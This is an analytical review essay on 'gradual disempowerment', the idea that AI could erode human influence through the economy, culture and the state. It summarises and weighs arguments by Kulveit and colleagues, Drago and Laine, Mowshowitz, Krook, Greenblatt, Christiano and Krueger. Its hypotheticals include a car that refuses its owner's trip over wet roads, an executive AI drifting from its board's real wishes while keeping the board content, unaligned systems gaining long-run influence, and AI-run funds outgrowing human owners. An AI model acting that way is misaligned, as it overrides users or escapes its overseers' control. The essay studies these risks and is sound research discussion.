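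Songs are fairly harmless, but the same process could apply to political ideas, moral advice and companionship, which Kulveit and colleagues include among the roles AI could fill more competitively than people. Someone who talks to an AI companion for several hours a day may pick up opinions from it as well as comfort. If the company that runs it earns more when users stay longer, its engineers have reason to look for whatever keeps people talking, including loneliness and other weaknesses. This could change users' politics even if no one at the company intends it.

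If AI systems eventually do most of the writing, repeating and choosing of ideas, an idea could spread without benefiting any person. That includes the idea that people should hand over more decisions to AI. Culture could also change too fast for people to learn from their mistakes, because a harmful fashion might spread and mutate several times before its effects were clear.

This is the most speculative of the three cases. Economists can measure and model wages, but there is no equivalent measure of people's influence over their culture. It is also unclear at what point the process would become irreversible, since people can keep making music and arguing with their friends even if AI systems produce far more songs and arguments. The stronger version of the worry is that human culture could survive as a hobby but lose most people's attention, while AI systems supply the ideas that guide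 elections and investments.

### The state

States depend on people for money, force and administration. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on work has reason to keep its people healthy, educated and employed. A ruler who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers and police who will obey, and some of them may have relatives in the crowd. States also need people to write laws, judge cases and carry out decisions, and those people can object or resign.

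Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove each of these constraints. Revenue could come from AI companies. Automated surveillance and weapons could replace much of the security forces, which would make protest and revolution less likely to succeed. AI systems could draft and apply laws, which might grow too complicated for any human lawyer to follow. Citizens would then need AI systems to find out what their rights were and to argue for them.

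States have good reasons to rely on AI. It could process benefit claims faster and spot fraud better, and a government that refused to use it might fall behind other countries militarily. Elections could continue throughout this change, but voting might become the only remaining reason for the state to listen to its citizens, when in the past it had several.

#### How far the comparison with oil states goes

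The historical analogy is the *rentier state*, which lives on income from a resource such as oil and needs little tax from its people. Its rulers can avoid much of the bargaining that takes place when rulers need taxes and taxpayers can demand something in return. By the same logic, Kulveit and colleagues expect states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to have little incentive to ensure their citizens are represented.

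Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed a literature that had grown to hundreds of studies since 2001, and found robust evidence that oil wealth tends to make authoritarian governments last longer and to increase some kinds of corruption. For countries such as Canada or Japan, however, the relevant question would be whether such wealth can turn a democracy into a dictatorship, not whether it helps an existing dictatorship survive. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it still has them. Other political scientists doubt that there is any general law, and some of today's oil-rich autocracies may well have been just as autocratic without the oil.

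AI income would also differ from oil income. Even a very rich oil state needs soldiers, clerks and doctors. A state with advanced AI might not, so its citizens would have less leverage. On the other hand, oil keeps its value in the ground, while an AI company has to keep improving its product to stay ahead of competitors. If competition pushed the price of AI down towards its cost, there might be little profit to tax. Most of the benefit would then go to the people and firms that use AI, and the government would need other sources of revenue.

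The comparison is therefore decent evidence that governments can neglect people they don't need. It is much weaker evidence that a well-established democracy would stop obeying its voters. To support that claim, Kulveit and colleagues rely on what happens when the economy, culture and the state all change together.

### One failure leads to another

Suppose wages in a rich democracy fall by half over ten years. People still have their political rights and elect a government that taxes AI companies and pays every adult a monthly income. Living standards recover, and for most people the policy is a success. It is hard to think of a better response.

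If AI replaced workers and the government supported them, they would depend on the government for income, whereas today the government depends on them for tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people would be protecting themselves against the failure of one system by relying more on another. Workers can now influence the economy through their wages and the state through their votes, but without wages they would have to rely on their votes to influence both.

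Meanwhile the AI companies have become the government's main source of revenue, and perhaps also the supplier of the software that runs its ministries and army. They would like to pay less tax. Kulveit and colleagues expect such companies to spend some of their money on influencing policy and public opinion, which would bring them more money and influence. Carvalho describes a harsher method. If a few companies controlled a critical input to the whole economy, they could cut off a country's access to it, which would amount to a national strike. Workers used to have the power to strike, but in this example they no longer have any work to withhold.

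Culture matters when voters try to respond. If they get much of their news and advice from AI systems that the same companies operate, they may hear more about the cost of the monthly payments than about the reasons for them. A later government freezes the payments or attaches conditions. Voters could still vote it out, but they would need to agree on what had gone wrong, and the next government would depend on the same companies.

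None of the later steps has to happen. Retired people do little paid work and live partly on payments from the state, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. This shows that voting can protect people whose labour the economy doesn't need. The counterexample is only partial, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and the state still needs those workers. If nearly everyone were in the pensioners' position, there would be no such group to defend them, but far more voters would share their interest, which might make the payments very hard to cut.

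Kulveit and colleagues pay more attention to forces that speed up disempowerment than to those that might slow it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) builds a sociological critique around this imbalance. He objects that all the feedback in their scenario reinforces the risk, as if people would lose power without organised opposition. His examples of such opposition include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and, more recently, the Writers Guild of America, whose members used a strike to demand rules on AI. He also notes that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers.

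Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated security forces would contain a revolt. That may be true at the end of the process, but before then there would be a period when many people have already lost income and the police and soldiers are still human. The length of this period could matter more than the eventual strength of the security forces. The Luddites are not an encouraging precedent for resistance, since Jedlička himself says that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. But opposition doesn't have to stop AI everywhere to change the outcome. Jedlička expects the European Union, the United States and China to take different paths because their institutions differ, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe the final loss of power as global. For the loss to be global, the countries that automate fastest must be able to outcompete or pressure the rest.

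### How would AI systems end up with the resources?

Falling wages explain why workers lose influence, but not why the owners of AI companies would lose it too. If humans receive the profits, the result looks more like power concentration than gradual disempowerment.

The model behind the paper's wage graph illustrates this gap. Korinek and Suh assume one representative household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When its wages collapse, its income from capital more than makes up for the loss. After full automation in the baseline scenario, the economy grows by 18% a year and the household's spending grows with it. Consumers in this model never lose control of production. Kulveit and colleagues need two further assumptions to get from the wage collapse to disempowerment: that most people own little capital, and that the people who own a lot eventually lose control as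 well.

The first is true in most countries today. For the second, the paper's main mechanism is delegation, which the trading firm's board found costly to reverse. Over time, an owner may still be entitled to dividends but understand very little about the business that pays them. This weakens the owner's control without transferring anything to the AI system. Shareholders of large companies already delegate most decisions to managers, but they can still sell their shares or vote the managers out.

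Selection among owners would be a stronger mechanism. Korinek and Suh's parameter values imply that the household eventually saves 56% of output and spends the rest on itself. If a court allowed an AI-run fund with no human beneficiaries to own property and reinvest everything, then by the same equations the fund's capital would grow by 40% a year, compared with 18% for the household's. A fund that started with as much capital as the household would have at least five times as much as the household after ten years. People would be getting richer rapidly and nobody would have stolen anything, but the fund would soon own most of the economy and would never spend money on human needs.

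This calculation assumes the fund can keep what it earns. Parliaments could ban ownership without a human beneficiary, or tax it heavily, and human owners would have an obvious interest in such a law. Whether AI comes to hold resources therefore depends on whether states will still act for any humans. The argument that they will stop doing so is strongest for ordinary citizens and weakest for the rich and well connected.

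Carvalho also thinks that AI could break the mutual dependence between capital and labour, and that elites would then have no reason to support a universal basic income. But in his account, human elites keep power and use it against everyone else. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. The critical Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* raises the same difficulty from an AI safety perspective. It finds no comparably plausible way for all humans to lose power without AI misalignment playing a crucial part.

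### From lost influence to extinction

In the January paper's summary for a general audience, Kulveit and colleagues reason that the loss of power would be global and permanent, that human flourishing takes up a substantial share of the world's resources, and that disempowerment could therefore plausibly lead to "human extinction or similar outcomes". If people can't pay, vote or fight for land and clean water, they keep these resources only as long as whoever is in charge has some reason to let them.

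A common reply is that looking after people would cost very little in such a rich economy. This is less true of land and minerals, whose supply is fixed, than of manufactured goods and medical advice, which should get cheaper. In an extension of their model, Korinek and Suh assume that such fixed resources earn 10% of all income. The price of these resources then rises in step with output, so setting aside a tenth of them for people would cost about 1% of output no matter how large the economy became. In the same extension, wages peak after about ten years and then fall, even though people never run out of tasks that only they can do.

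One per cent of resources is a small sacrifice for anyone who cares about human survival, but it is still a loss, and a company or state under intense competition might not accept it without a reason. For lost influence to lead to extinction, either no powerful person, institution or AI system would have to care enough about people to give up a small part of its resources for them, or competition would have to remove the ones that do. The paper gives reasons to fear the second possibility, but it doesn't show that competition would be that intense everywhere and for that long. It also acknowledges that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, which is a reason for concern but only weak evidence about where the process ends.

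A permanent loss of influence could still count as existential without this step, even if people stayed prosperous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to get their influence back. A society in which AI systems do nearly all the work would not meet this test if people could still change the laws, replace the systems or run essential services themselves.

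## What other versions of the idea appeared in 2025?

In 2025, several other writers described how people could lose influence because of AI, but they disagreed about who would gain it. Carvalho dated the first version of his essay 29 January, one day after Kulveit and colleagues posted their paper, so he probably reached his view independently. Unlike them, he expected a human elite to stay in power.

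### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Drago and Laine (April 2025), argues that powerful organisations treat ordinary people well for two reasons. People bring in money as taxpayers and workers, and they can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or revolting. Tax revenue gives governments a reason to build schools, and a software company offers its engineers free meals because they could leave for a competitor. Once AI does the work, neither expense pays for itself. Drago and Laine call this loss of any incentive to invest in people the intelligence curse.

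In Drago and Laine's account, the change starts with junior office jobs. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's tasks 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Most firms would at first hire fewer graduates, then none, rather than dismiss anyone. A recession might then push them to cut the remaining junior posts. As the systems improved, the same would happen to managers and, in a few firms, to the chief executive, though they call this last stage their most speculative. They also expect social mobility to stop, because even exceptional talent would no longer be scarce enough to make a poor person rich.

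A common reply is that people will always want humans to do some jobs. Drago and Laine accept that most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, but doubt anyone would still have a reason to fund the school.

The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with diverse economies. Kulveit and colleagues used the same comparison when they discussed rentier states. One of Drago and Laine's examples is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, while about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This example is weak evidence because untapped minerals bring in no revenue, and because the World Bank, in the passage they quote, blames much of the poverty on war and political upheaval.

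Drago and Laine have a better comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand live births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think the difference arises because rulers who face a credible threat of revolt provide public services to win support. Resource money alone therefore doesn't determine how a state treats its people. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who gives in to such a threat can later return to repression, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones could make the threat no longer credible. They conclude that a country probably needs to be a democracy to escape the curse.

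Drago and Laine also give a warning sign that anyone can check. They say the curse is taking hold when other countries' government revenue starts to look like that of Norway, where oil supplies about 30%, or Saudi Arabia, where it supplies about 75%. In the average rich country, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in 2022. But Norway treats its citizens very well, so a high figure would show that a government could neglect its people and still fund itself, not that it was doing so.

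#### What Drago and Laine would do

Their programme is to "avert", "diffuse" and "democratize". Averting means making catastrophes less likely through alignment research, more secure software and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. They want this partly because governments centralise power when they are frightened. They oppose putting advanced AI under a single national project because whoever ran it would also control the economy.

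Diffusing means spreading AI widely. In the short term, Drago and Laine want tools that make workers more productive without replacing them, and they thought such tools would work for at least a few years. Part of their evidence came from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. On METR's trend at the time, it would take almost seven years for AI to handle month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. Progress has since sped up. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (May 2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete at METR's 80% reliability level doubles every 4.2 months, compared with the seven months that Drago and Laine cited. At the faster rate, AI would reach month-long tasks in about four years instead of almost seven.

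In the longer term, Drago and Laine want developers to align AI systems to individual users. Each person would have AI agents that earn money for them and draw on their judgement and local knowledge. This would keep people economically useful only while the agents need that judgement. After that, people would only own the agents and would depend on the law to protect their property. Drago and Laine admit that helping people compete isn't a permanent fix, but think it would give democracies time to adapt. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, which would rule out AI-run funds that could outgrow human owners.

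Democratizing includes campaign finance reform, faster courts and legislatures, and perhaps a public fund that owns part of highly automated companies and pays citizens a share of the profits. In *Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine*, a later page for applicants to the AI safety training programme MATS, Drago and Laine say they are quite sceptical of pure cash transfers because governments would have no incentive to continue them. They also founded Workshop Labs to build models aligned to individual users. The company has since joined Thinking Machines, another AI company.

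Extinction gets little attention in the essays. When a reader of the forum version of *The Intelligence Curse* pointed this out, one of the authors replied that most of the intended audience was not on the forum, and that catastrophic risks short of extinction justified the same work on alignment.

### Disempowerment as the default

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, responded soon after the January paper appeared. He strongly agreed with it but thought it understated its case. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that gradual disempowerment could happen, while Mowshowitz called it the baseline, meaning what happens if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. He thought people were unlikely to survive it for long.

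He divided the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people must align AI systems to their users and developers and prevent catastrophic misuse. In Phase 2, they must find a stable way to stay in control of systems that are better than they are at almost everything. Success in Phase 1 only gives them the chance to attempt Phase 2. One reader liked this account but worried that people would take the phases as a sequence, even though competition between countries already makes alignment harder.

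Mowshowitz asked readers to imagine that everyone has a superintelligent AI system that obeys only its user. For example, one retailer might let its system set prices and choose suppliers, while a rival makes a manager approve each of its system's decisions. The manager is slower than the system and makes worse choices, so the rival loses customers until it removes the manager or closes. Mowshowitz expected every person, company and government to face the same pressure.

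The economist Tyler Cowen had objected that AI systems in America and China were unlikely to collude against people, so checks and balances would probably last. Mowshowitz answered that the argument doesn't require collusion. He thought competition among AI systems made things worse for people, because no one, including the AI systems, would be able to stop the process. He also doubted that governments listen to people mainly because governments need tax revenue. He thought it mattered more that people could strike, rebel or otherwise not be there to do the work.

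His conclusion assumes that owners will lose practical control of their AI systems, because an owner who lets a system pursue a goal freely will beat one who keeps interfering. He wanted the January paper to state this premise openly. The retailer example supports only part of it, since the winning retailer's shareholders might still be able to replace a system that served them badly. Keeping that power might not hurt them much if they seldom used it. Mowshowitz answered that many people will choose to make their systems fully independent. Even a few such systems might be enough for his conclusion to hold if they reinvested everything they earned, but he didn't estimate how many there would be or how fast they would grow.

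He had little faith in the available remedies. He thought taxes on AI revenue were worth trying, but expected rules on human oversight to produce officials who approve whatever the AI system recommends. The obvious course was to hold off building superintelligence until someone had a solution, but he considered that politically infeasible. His fallback was to build an aligned system under tight control and ask it what to do. This would have to happen before developers released such systems widely, because he thought a release might be impossible to undo.

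### The responsible choice

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the January paper, made its argument in the *Guardian* in May 2025. He wrote that most big AI companies had teams working on rogue AI, but that people could lose control in a more mundane way, by becoming obsolete. AI systems would be cheaper than people at first and better later, until using them seemed the only responsible choice for legal rulings or healthcare decisions. This helps explain why conscientious people would go along with the process. A hospital director, for example, would put patients at risk by keeping a human doctor on a task that an AI system did more safely. Duvenaud had also commented on drafts of *The Intelligence Curse*, so its agreement with the January paper isn't independent support.

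That March, Krook (2025), a researcher at the University of Antwerp, applied similar reasoning to individuals in *When Autonomy Breaks*. Krook assumed that AI would become much more intelligent than people and would act in their best interests. People could then either follow its advice and stop running their own lives, or make their own decisions and live worse. Krook expected most people to follow the advice about food, then careers, then partners. Institutions would also come to prefer the AI system's decisions, and people would lose the skill to make their own.

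Krook compared the result to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over the affairs of someone it considers unable to manage them. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021 while she continued to perform. Krook argued that advanced AI could put all of humanity in her position, with a guardian that really would make better decisions.

Krook's most concrete example is driving. He cites insurance data showing that cars driven by Waymo's software had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The gap is so large that some people already ask whether humans have a duty to stop driving. Krook then imagines a more capable car that refuses to take its owner to a friend's birthday party because the roads are wet. The data support the claim that letting software drive can be sensible, but they aren't evidence that cars will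 overrule their owners. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, and the car gives a blind person more freedom.

His evidence on lost skills is mixed. In a survey of 319 office workers by Microsoft researchers, those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. But the workers were judging their own effort, and they may have trusted AI most on easy tasks that needed little thought. The survey couldn't show whether they had lost the ability to think critically or just hadn't used it.

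Krook also assumes that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy, and he defends this with a comparison to slave owners who claimed their slaves were happy. Someone who doesn't share this assumption could accept all his predictions and not mind. As a remedy, he briefly proposes that people should prefer AI that supports human decisions to AI that replaces them. This is in tension with his own argument, because if AI alone makes better decisions than a person with an AI assistant, people will still be tempted to hand decisions over.

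### How risk taxonomies treated the idea

Some of these worries appeared in lists of AI risks before 2025. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which sorts risks from many earlier publications, has a category called "loss of human agency and autonomy". It covers individuals who rely on AI for decisions about spending, careers and relationships, and organisations that hand over control to cut costs or stay competitive.

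Chin gave "gradual loss of control" its own entry in 2025. In his pathway, AI systems with general capabilities become available, they displace human labour, and then people lose autonomy. In the detailed version, people can no longer earn enough to meet basic needs.

Chin also suggests countermeasures based on the labels he gave this risk. Because many agents are involved, he suggests mapping how they interact. Because the causes are non-linear, he suggests a method from safety engineering that examines a whole system for unsafe interactions, even where no single part has failed. For unintentional risks, he proposes better accountability and investigations into what caused an incident. Such investigations suit a market crash better than gradual disempowerment, which might never produce an incident.

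He also classifies the harm as "internalized", meaning it falls mainly on those directly involved in the activity. That label fits badly, since a translator who has never used AI could lose her income and influence when her clients use it.

*The AI risk repository*'s broader category also remained in use in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, where it covered people who become unable to think for themselves and people who no longer shape their own lives. In one of the study's examples, most people delegate decisions to tools from the two leading AI companies, whose owners gain influence as a result. An anonymous expert mentioned gradual disempowerment when explaining why they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% if nothing changes. A single category therefore includes Krook's concern about individuals, Drago and Laine's concern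 about powerful companies, and the concern about whole societies in the January paper.

### Where the versions conflict

| Version | Who ends up with power? | What drives the loss? | Must AI be misaligned? | What is the remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Possibly no human | The economy, culture and the state stop needing people, and each makes the others worse | No | Measure and protect human influence; learn how to align whole societies |
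| Drago and Laine | States, companies and rich owners, at least at first | Investing in people no longer pays | No | Prevent catastrophes, spread AI widely and strengthen democracy |
| Mowshowitz | AI systems | Anyone who keeps humans in charge loses to someone who doesn't | No | Hold AI back together, or ask an aligned system for a solution |
| Krook | A benevolent AI guardian | People prefer better decisions to their own, then lose the skill to decide | No; he assumes it is aligned | Use AI to support human decisions |
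| Chin | Not specified | AI displaces human labour | No | Manage how society adopts AI and meet people's basic needs |

In all these versions, people can lose power even if AI isn't misaligned, but the versions lead to different policies. Suppose a government gave every citizen a free AI system that reliably served that citizen's interests. Drago and Laine would have much of what they want. Mowshowitz would see this as close to the world in which people lose control, because everyone would have to let their system act alone or fall behind. Krook would object even if nobody fell behind, since each citizen would have a guardian. Drago and Laine disagree with Mowshowitz on the factual question of whether people with loyal AI systems could hold their own against companies and states with better ones. They differ with Krook largely over values, because he objects to a system that looks after people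 too well, whereas they worry that powerful organisations will neglect people.

The versions also conflict over who ends up in charge. If a few people still command the AI systems, as Carvalho expects and as Drago and Laine expect for a time, the outcome is what 80,000 Hours calls power concentration. Breaking up the largest AI company would then be an obvious step. But on Mowshowitz's account, a breakup could make matters worse by adding competitors to a race in which anyone who keeps humans in charge is already at a disadvantage. People who worry about gradual disempowerment could therefore disagree about whether to break up the company.

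## Would aligned AI systems be enough to prevent it?

Among researchers who worried mainly about AI takeover, the central objection to the January paper was that if every AI system reliably did what its user wanted, people could use those systems to protect their own power, and humanity as a whole would not lose control. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised it in a comment on the paper's LessWrong announcement, and several of the paper's authors replied there.

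Greenblatt admitted he hadn't read the paper in detail. When another reader complained that a few opinions without arguments were getting so many votes, he agreed and voted against his own comment. One of the paper's authors defended him because he had raised an obvious objection that the paper didn't directly address.

### Greenblatt's case

Greenblatt's claim applied only if people had solved single-single alignment and the solution had a low *alignment tax*. This tax is the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that someone accepts to make an AI system aligned. If it is high, careless developers can get ahead of careful ones.

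Suppose the directors of a shipping company are considering letting an AI system run it, with no human able to overrule the system. They could ask an honest, capable AI adviser what would happen, and choose a different arrangement if it predicted that they would end up powerless. Greenblatt found it hard to believe that people could solve alignment and then never ask such a question, or not take the answer seriously.

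The directors only have to want to keep their own power. They don't have to be public-spirited or reach an agreement with anyone else. Greenblatt thought that almost no one who controls an organisation would put an AI system in charge of it and align that system to a mission statement instead of to themselves, because doing so would be so obviously against their interests. Shareholders and ministers have the same motive. If a few organisations went astray anyway, everyone else could take them to court, and even one that kept its resources would have only part of the world's total.

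Greenblatt did not object to letting AI systems make the decisions, because a loyal system that runs a company better than its owners could is good for the owners. To him, the important question was who ultimately gets to spend the profits. Another commenter tested this by comparing two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One employs a person for $5,000 and five AI workers for $1,000 each, while the other employs ten AI workers. If a person and an AI worker produce the same amount, the second company produces two thirds more for the same money, and investors will prefer it. Greenblatt accepted that people might soon all be out of work for this reason, but the second company's human shareholders would still receive its profits.

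He also thought the owners could easily afford to keep everyone else alive, since feeding humanity costs about 1% of world output today and would cost a smaller fraction of a much larger economy. The other commenter replied that food was a low standard, and that letting people live as comfortably as they do now would take roughly all of today's output.

Greenblatt claimed only that *some* humans would stay in control unless AI systems were misaligned, and he didn't expect the typical person to find this reassuring. He worried about small groups using AI to seize power, and thought it quite plausible that conflict during the transition would kill more than half of humanity. He conceded that, in principle, everyone could compete for power in ways that damaged everyone else until no human had much left, but he saw no very plausible way for this to happen and didn't think the paper had described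 one.

### The earlier dispute over the production web

Greenblatt cited earlier replies by Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano to Critch's 2021 post about the production web, a network of automated companies that eventually uses up the resources people need.

Kosoy thought the story described ordinary misalignment, because the management software didn't serve the goals of the companies that used it. She accepted that AI systems loyal to different users might still harm one another's users, as fishermen do when they overfish a shared lake. But users could ask loyal systems to design systems that cooperate better. Even an uncooperative system would have reason to become cooperative if it saw a small chance that its rivals would do the same. Kosoy considered this plausible and wanted more research on it.

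Christiano asked what a loyal automated chief executive would do at each stage of the story. It could automate the company, trade with other automated companies and reinvest as fast as its rivals while still serving the shareholders. If oxygen ran short, a system loyal to people would work as hard to secure the oxygen they need as other systems worked to build factories. It would also have good reason to tell the board what was going wrong.

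Critch answered with a story in which a company's board at first meets regularly with the automated chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to carry on without them. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every company's board wishes the others would stop, but they can't agree on a deal. In Critch's view the system is still highly aligned, because it is following an instruction to move faster.

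Christiano called such a system misaligned. He said that a system that keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting further from what the board really wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. He and Critch disagreed partly about what "aligned" means, since Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and Christiano was asking whether a system would knowingly act against its owners. They also disagreed about what researchers should work on. Christiano thought they could do the most good by making loyal systems cheaper to build, while Critch thought an additional researcher could do more by helping companies and countries reach agreements.

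They also disagreed about how much an owner loses by caring about anything besides growth. Christiano imagined an economy where people save 99% of their income on average and one person saves only 95%. He said that person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved, the loss is closer to a third. Either loss is small for that much growth.

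But this result depends heavily on people being very patient. By the same calculation, someone who saved only 50% would keep about 1% of their original share. People would therefore have to save almost as much as the most ruthless investor, or use taxes to recover some of what they lost. Christiano pointed out that taxes already move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

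### The strategy-stealing assumption

Greenblatt's argument relies on a more general idea from Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a proof about certain games in which an extra move never hurts. In such a game, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use it.

For AI, the assumption is that people with equally capable aligned systems can also use any plan an unaligned system could use to gain influence. If an unaligned system would build factories or buy computing power, an aligned one can do the same for its users, who can decide later how to use what it builds or buys. People who start with most of the world's resources should therefore keep roughly their share of influence. They don't have to copy the unaligned system's exact actions, since the argument only requires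 that an equally good plan exists for them.

Christiano gave an example where this fails to some extent. Suppose humans hold 99 of the world's 100 units of resources and an unaligned AI system holds the other one. The AI system spends everything on influencing the long-run future. Humans care about many other things, so they spend only a tenth of their resources on it, or 9.9 units. The AI system's share of long-run influence is then

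1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%,

which Christiano rounded to 10%. It started with 1% of the resources and ended up with about nine times that share of influence, but humans still have the other 91%. If they keep their 9.9 units fully invested, this part of their wealth will grow as fast as the AI system's, and the split will stay where it is. Christiano therefore treated the loss as happening once. If people keep dipping into the fund, they are in the position of the person who saves too little, and their share goes on shrinking.

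Some plans are hard to copy. One commenter pointed out that a rogue AI system might try to kill nearly everyone in a single surprise attack. People could respond in kind only if they knew the system existed before it struck. This problem is serious in a sudden takeover but matters less in gradual disempowerment, where no one attacks.

Wei Dai, another commenter, raised an objection that applies more directly to the gradual case. People may be unable to understand a subtle long-term plan, so a system that respects its users' wishes from moment to moment may be unable to carry it out. If the system acts without their understanding, it is no longer clear that they are in control. Wei Dai thought nobody had explained how one system could both defer to its users and compete with an AI that deferred to no one, so he didn't think people should assume by default that strategy-stealing would succeed.

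Another reader took the assumption to be about a single AI system, which would have to be equally good at pursuing everything people might want. A system might be excellent at increasing a company's revenue but only moderately good at helping its owner live well. Goals that are easy to specify would then advance faster than the others, as in Christiano's slow failure, even though the owner had asked for both.

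### Krueger's two teams

David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, thought Greenblatt was too optimistic about how well institutions work and underestimated competition. When computers can simulate a meeting in seconds, he argued, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for people to make a thoughtful decision will not survive. He also doubted that leaders who foresaw the loss of human control would change course. He expected leaders who cared most about their immediate political survival to replace them, and to feel powerful while handing over more and more decisions.

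To show how this works, Krueger described two competing teams of humans and AI systems. At the start of each week, the humans in each team decide whether to stay in charge. Team A asks its AI system to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same, provided its humans are sure to remain in charge. The more powerful team survives the week. Krueger predicted that Team A would survive, with its humans no longer in power.

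Krueger didn't say how much Team B's condition would cost. Suppose keeping humans in charge makes Team B 2% weaker each week than it would otherwise have been. After a year its strength relative to Team A's would be

0.98⁵² ≈ 0.35,

or about 35%. The result depends a great deal on the size of the cost and on how long it lasts:

| Cost to Team B (invented figures) | Strength relative to Team A after one year | After five years |
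|---|---|---|
| 2% every week | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% every week | 95% | 77% |
| 2% a week for ten weeks, then nothing | 82% | 82% |

These figures leave out Krueger's rule that only the stronger team survives. Under that rule, Team B would lose after the first week even if its cost were 0.1%. Greenblatt asked why both teams couldn't survive. Companies and countries often last for decades beside stronger rivals. Without the rule, Team B can also become more powerful in absolute terms while its relative position declines.

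Greenblatt also objected to what Team A and Team B asked for, suggesting that the humans in Team B should ask their system to make *them* as powerful as possible. A loyal system could then pursue power exactly as Team A's does, while leaving the long-run use of the resources to its humans and using a tiny fraction of them to keep those humans alive. The humans wouldn't have to approve each decision. Team B would lose almost nothing, and if only one team could win, it would have nearly an even chance.

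He then considered what would happen if alignment were still unsolved. In his version, two AI companies compete, and Team B's company could be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every value equally likely. It stops for a month to work on safety. To win, it must have started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. Greenblatt guessed that the month's work would succeed half the time, so Team B wins with an aligned system in

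2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

of cases, compared with the 1/2 chance it would have had if alignment were already solved. This is a large loss, but Team B suffers it because it couldn't align its AI system and its rival didn't try. Greenblatt therefore classed it as a failure of alignment.

Greenblatt thought the main difference between his view and Krueger's was that Krueger expected a permanent alignment tax, while he expected a one-off tax to achieve a good deal. In the third row of the table, which resembles Greenblatt's view, AI systems would help to keep their successors aligned after some initial work, and keeping humans in control would then require almost no sacrifice.

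Krueger had reasons to expect the cost to return. Even if a system is perfectly aligned, its users need evidence of this before they can responsibly trust it, and he expected good evidence to stay expensive. A company willing to release a system that only seems aligned would save that expense every time. An obedient system might also offer to build a successor that would make its user win but had only a 90% chance of being aligned, and the user could accept. If a company accepted five such offers in a row, and the risks were independent, the chance that all five successors were aligned would be about 59%, even though the first system had told the truth and followed instructions throughout.

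This is a good argument that aligned systems could lead to misaligned ones. It is weaker support for the January paper, because the danger in this example comes from an AI system that doesn't do what its user wants.

### Duvenaud and the cost of agreement

David Duvenaud conceded more, accepting that aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions might be enough and that a truly loyal system would try to help its user escape a destructive race. But he doubted that it would succeed, because competition takes place at so many levels. A company might reach an agreement with its competitors and then find their governments racing each other. He thought the main question was how much people would have to give up to coordinate. If it was little, they might be fine, but if it was a lot, they could walk into the trap with their "eyes wide open".

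Good advice doesn't help much in the second case. Two countries could each have an honest adviser that warned against putting AI in command of the army. If neither could check whether the other had done it, both might go ahead.

Carl Shulman, who had taken part in the 2021 discussion, argued that preventing such an outcome would be relatively easy. A few great powers and their allies accounted for a large share of the world economy. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year out of roughly $130 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion. These governments regulate companies, and have invaded small countries, for much less serious reasons than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Shulman thought that if their AI advisers told them unregulated automation would kill everyone, including the leaders themselves,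 they would have the motive and the power to stop it.

Shulman's argument works best when the danger is clear, deadly and controlled by a few large actors. He acknowledged that this could change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the great powers. A slow loss of influence is also less frightening than extinction, and many leaders might benefit from its early stages. Critch remained unconvinced. He estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race to give up control of their technology until humans died out this century, compared with about a 3% chance of a single AI power taking over the world.

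In Duvenaud's own example, a single government deploys a slightly superhuman AI system for its internal work. Some officials want the system's governing principles to put world peace first, others want domestic interests first, and the system ends up with a muddle of both. It never arranges international cooperation. Factions keep rewriting its principles until it mostly serves the growth of one part of the power structure and permanently pushes everyone else aside.

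Greenblatt agreed that aligning AI to a target seriously at odds with humanity's interests could cause an existential problem. This greatly narrows the dispute, because Duvenaud's government could have a system that followed its principles faithfully but still lacked single-single alignment in Greenblatt's sense, since it wouldn't represent any particular person.

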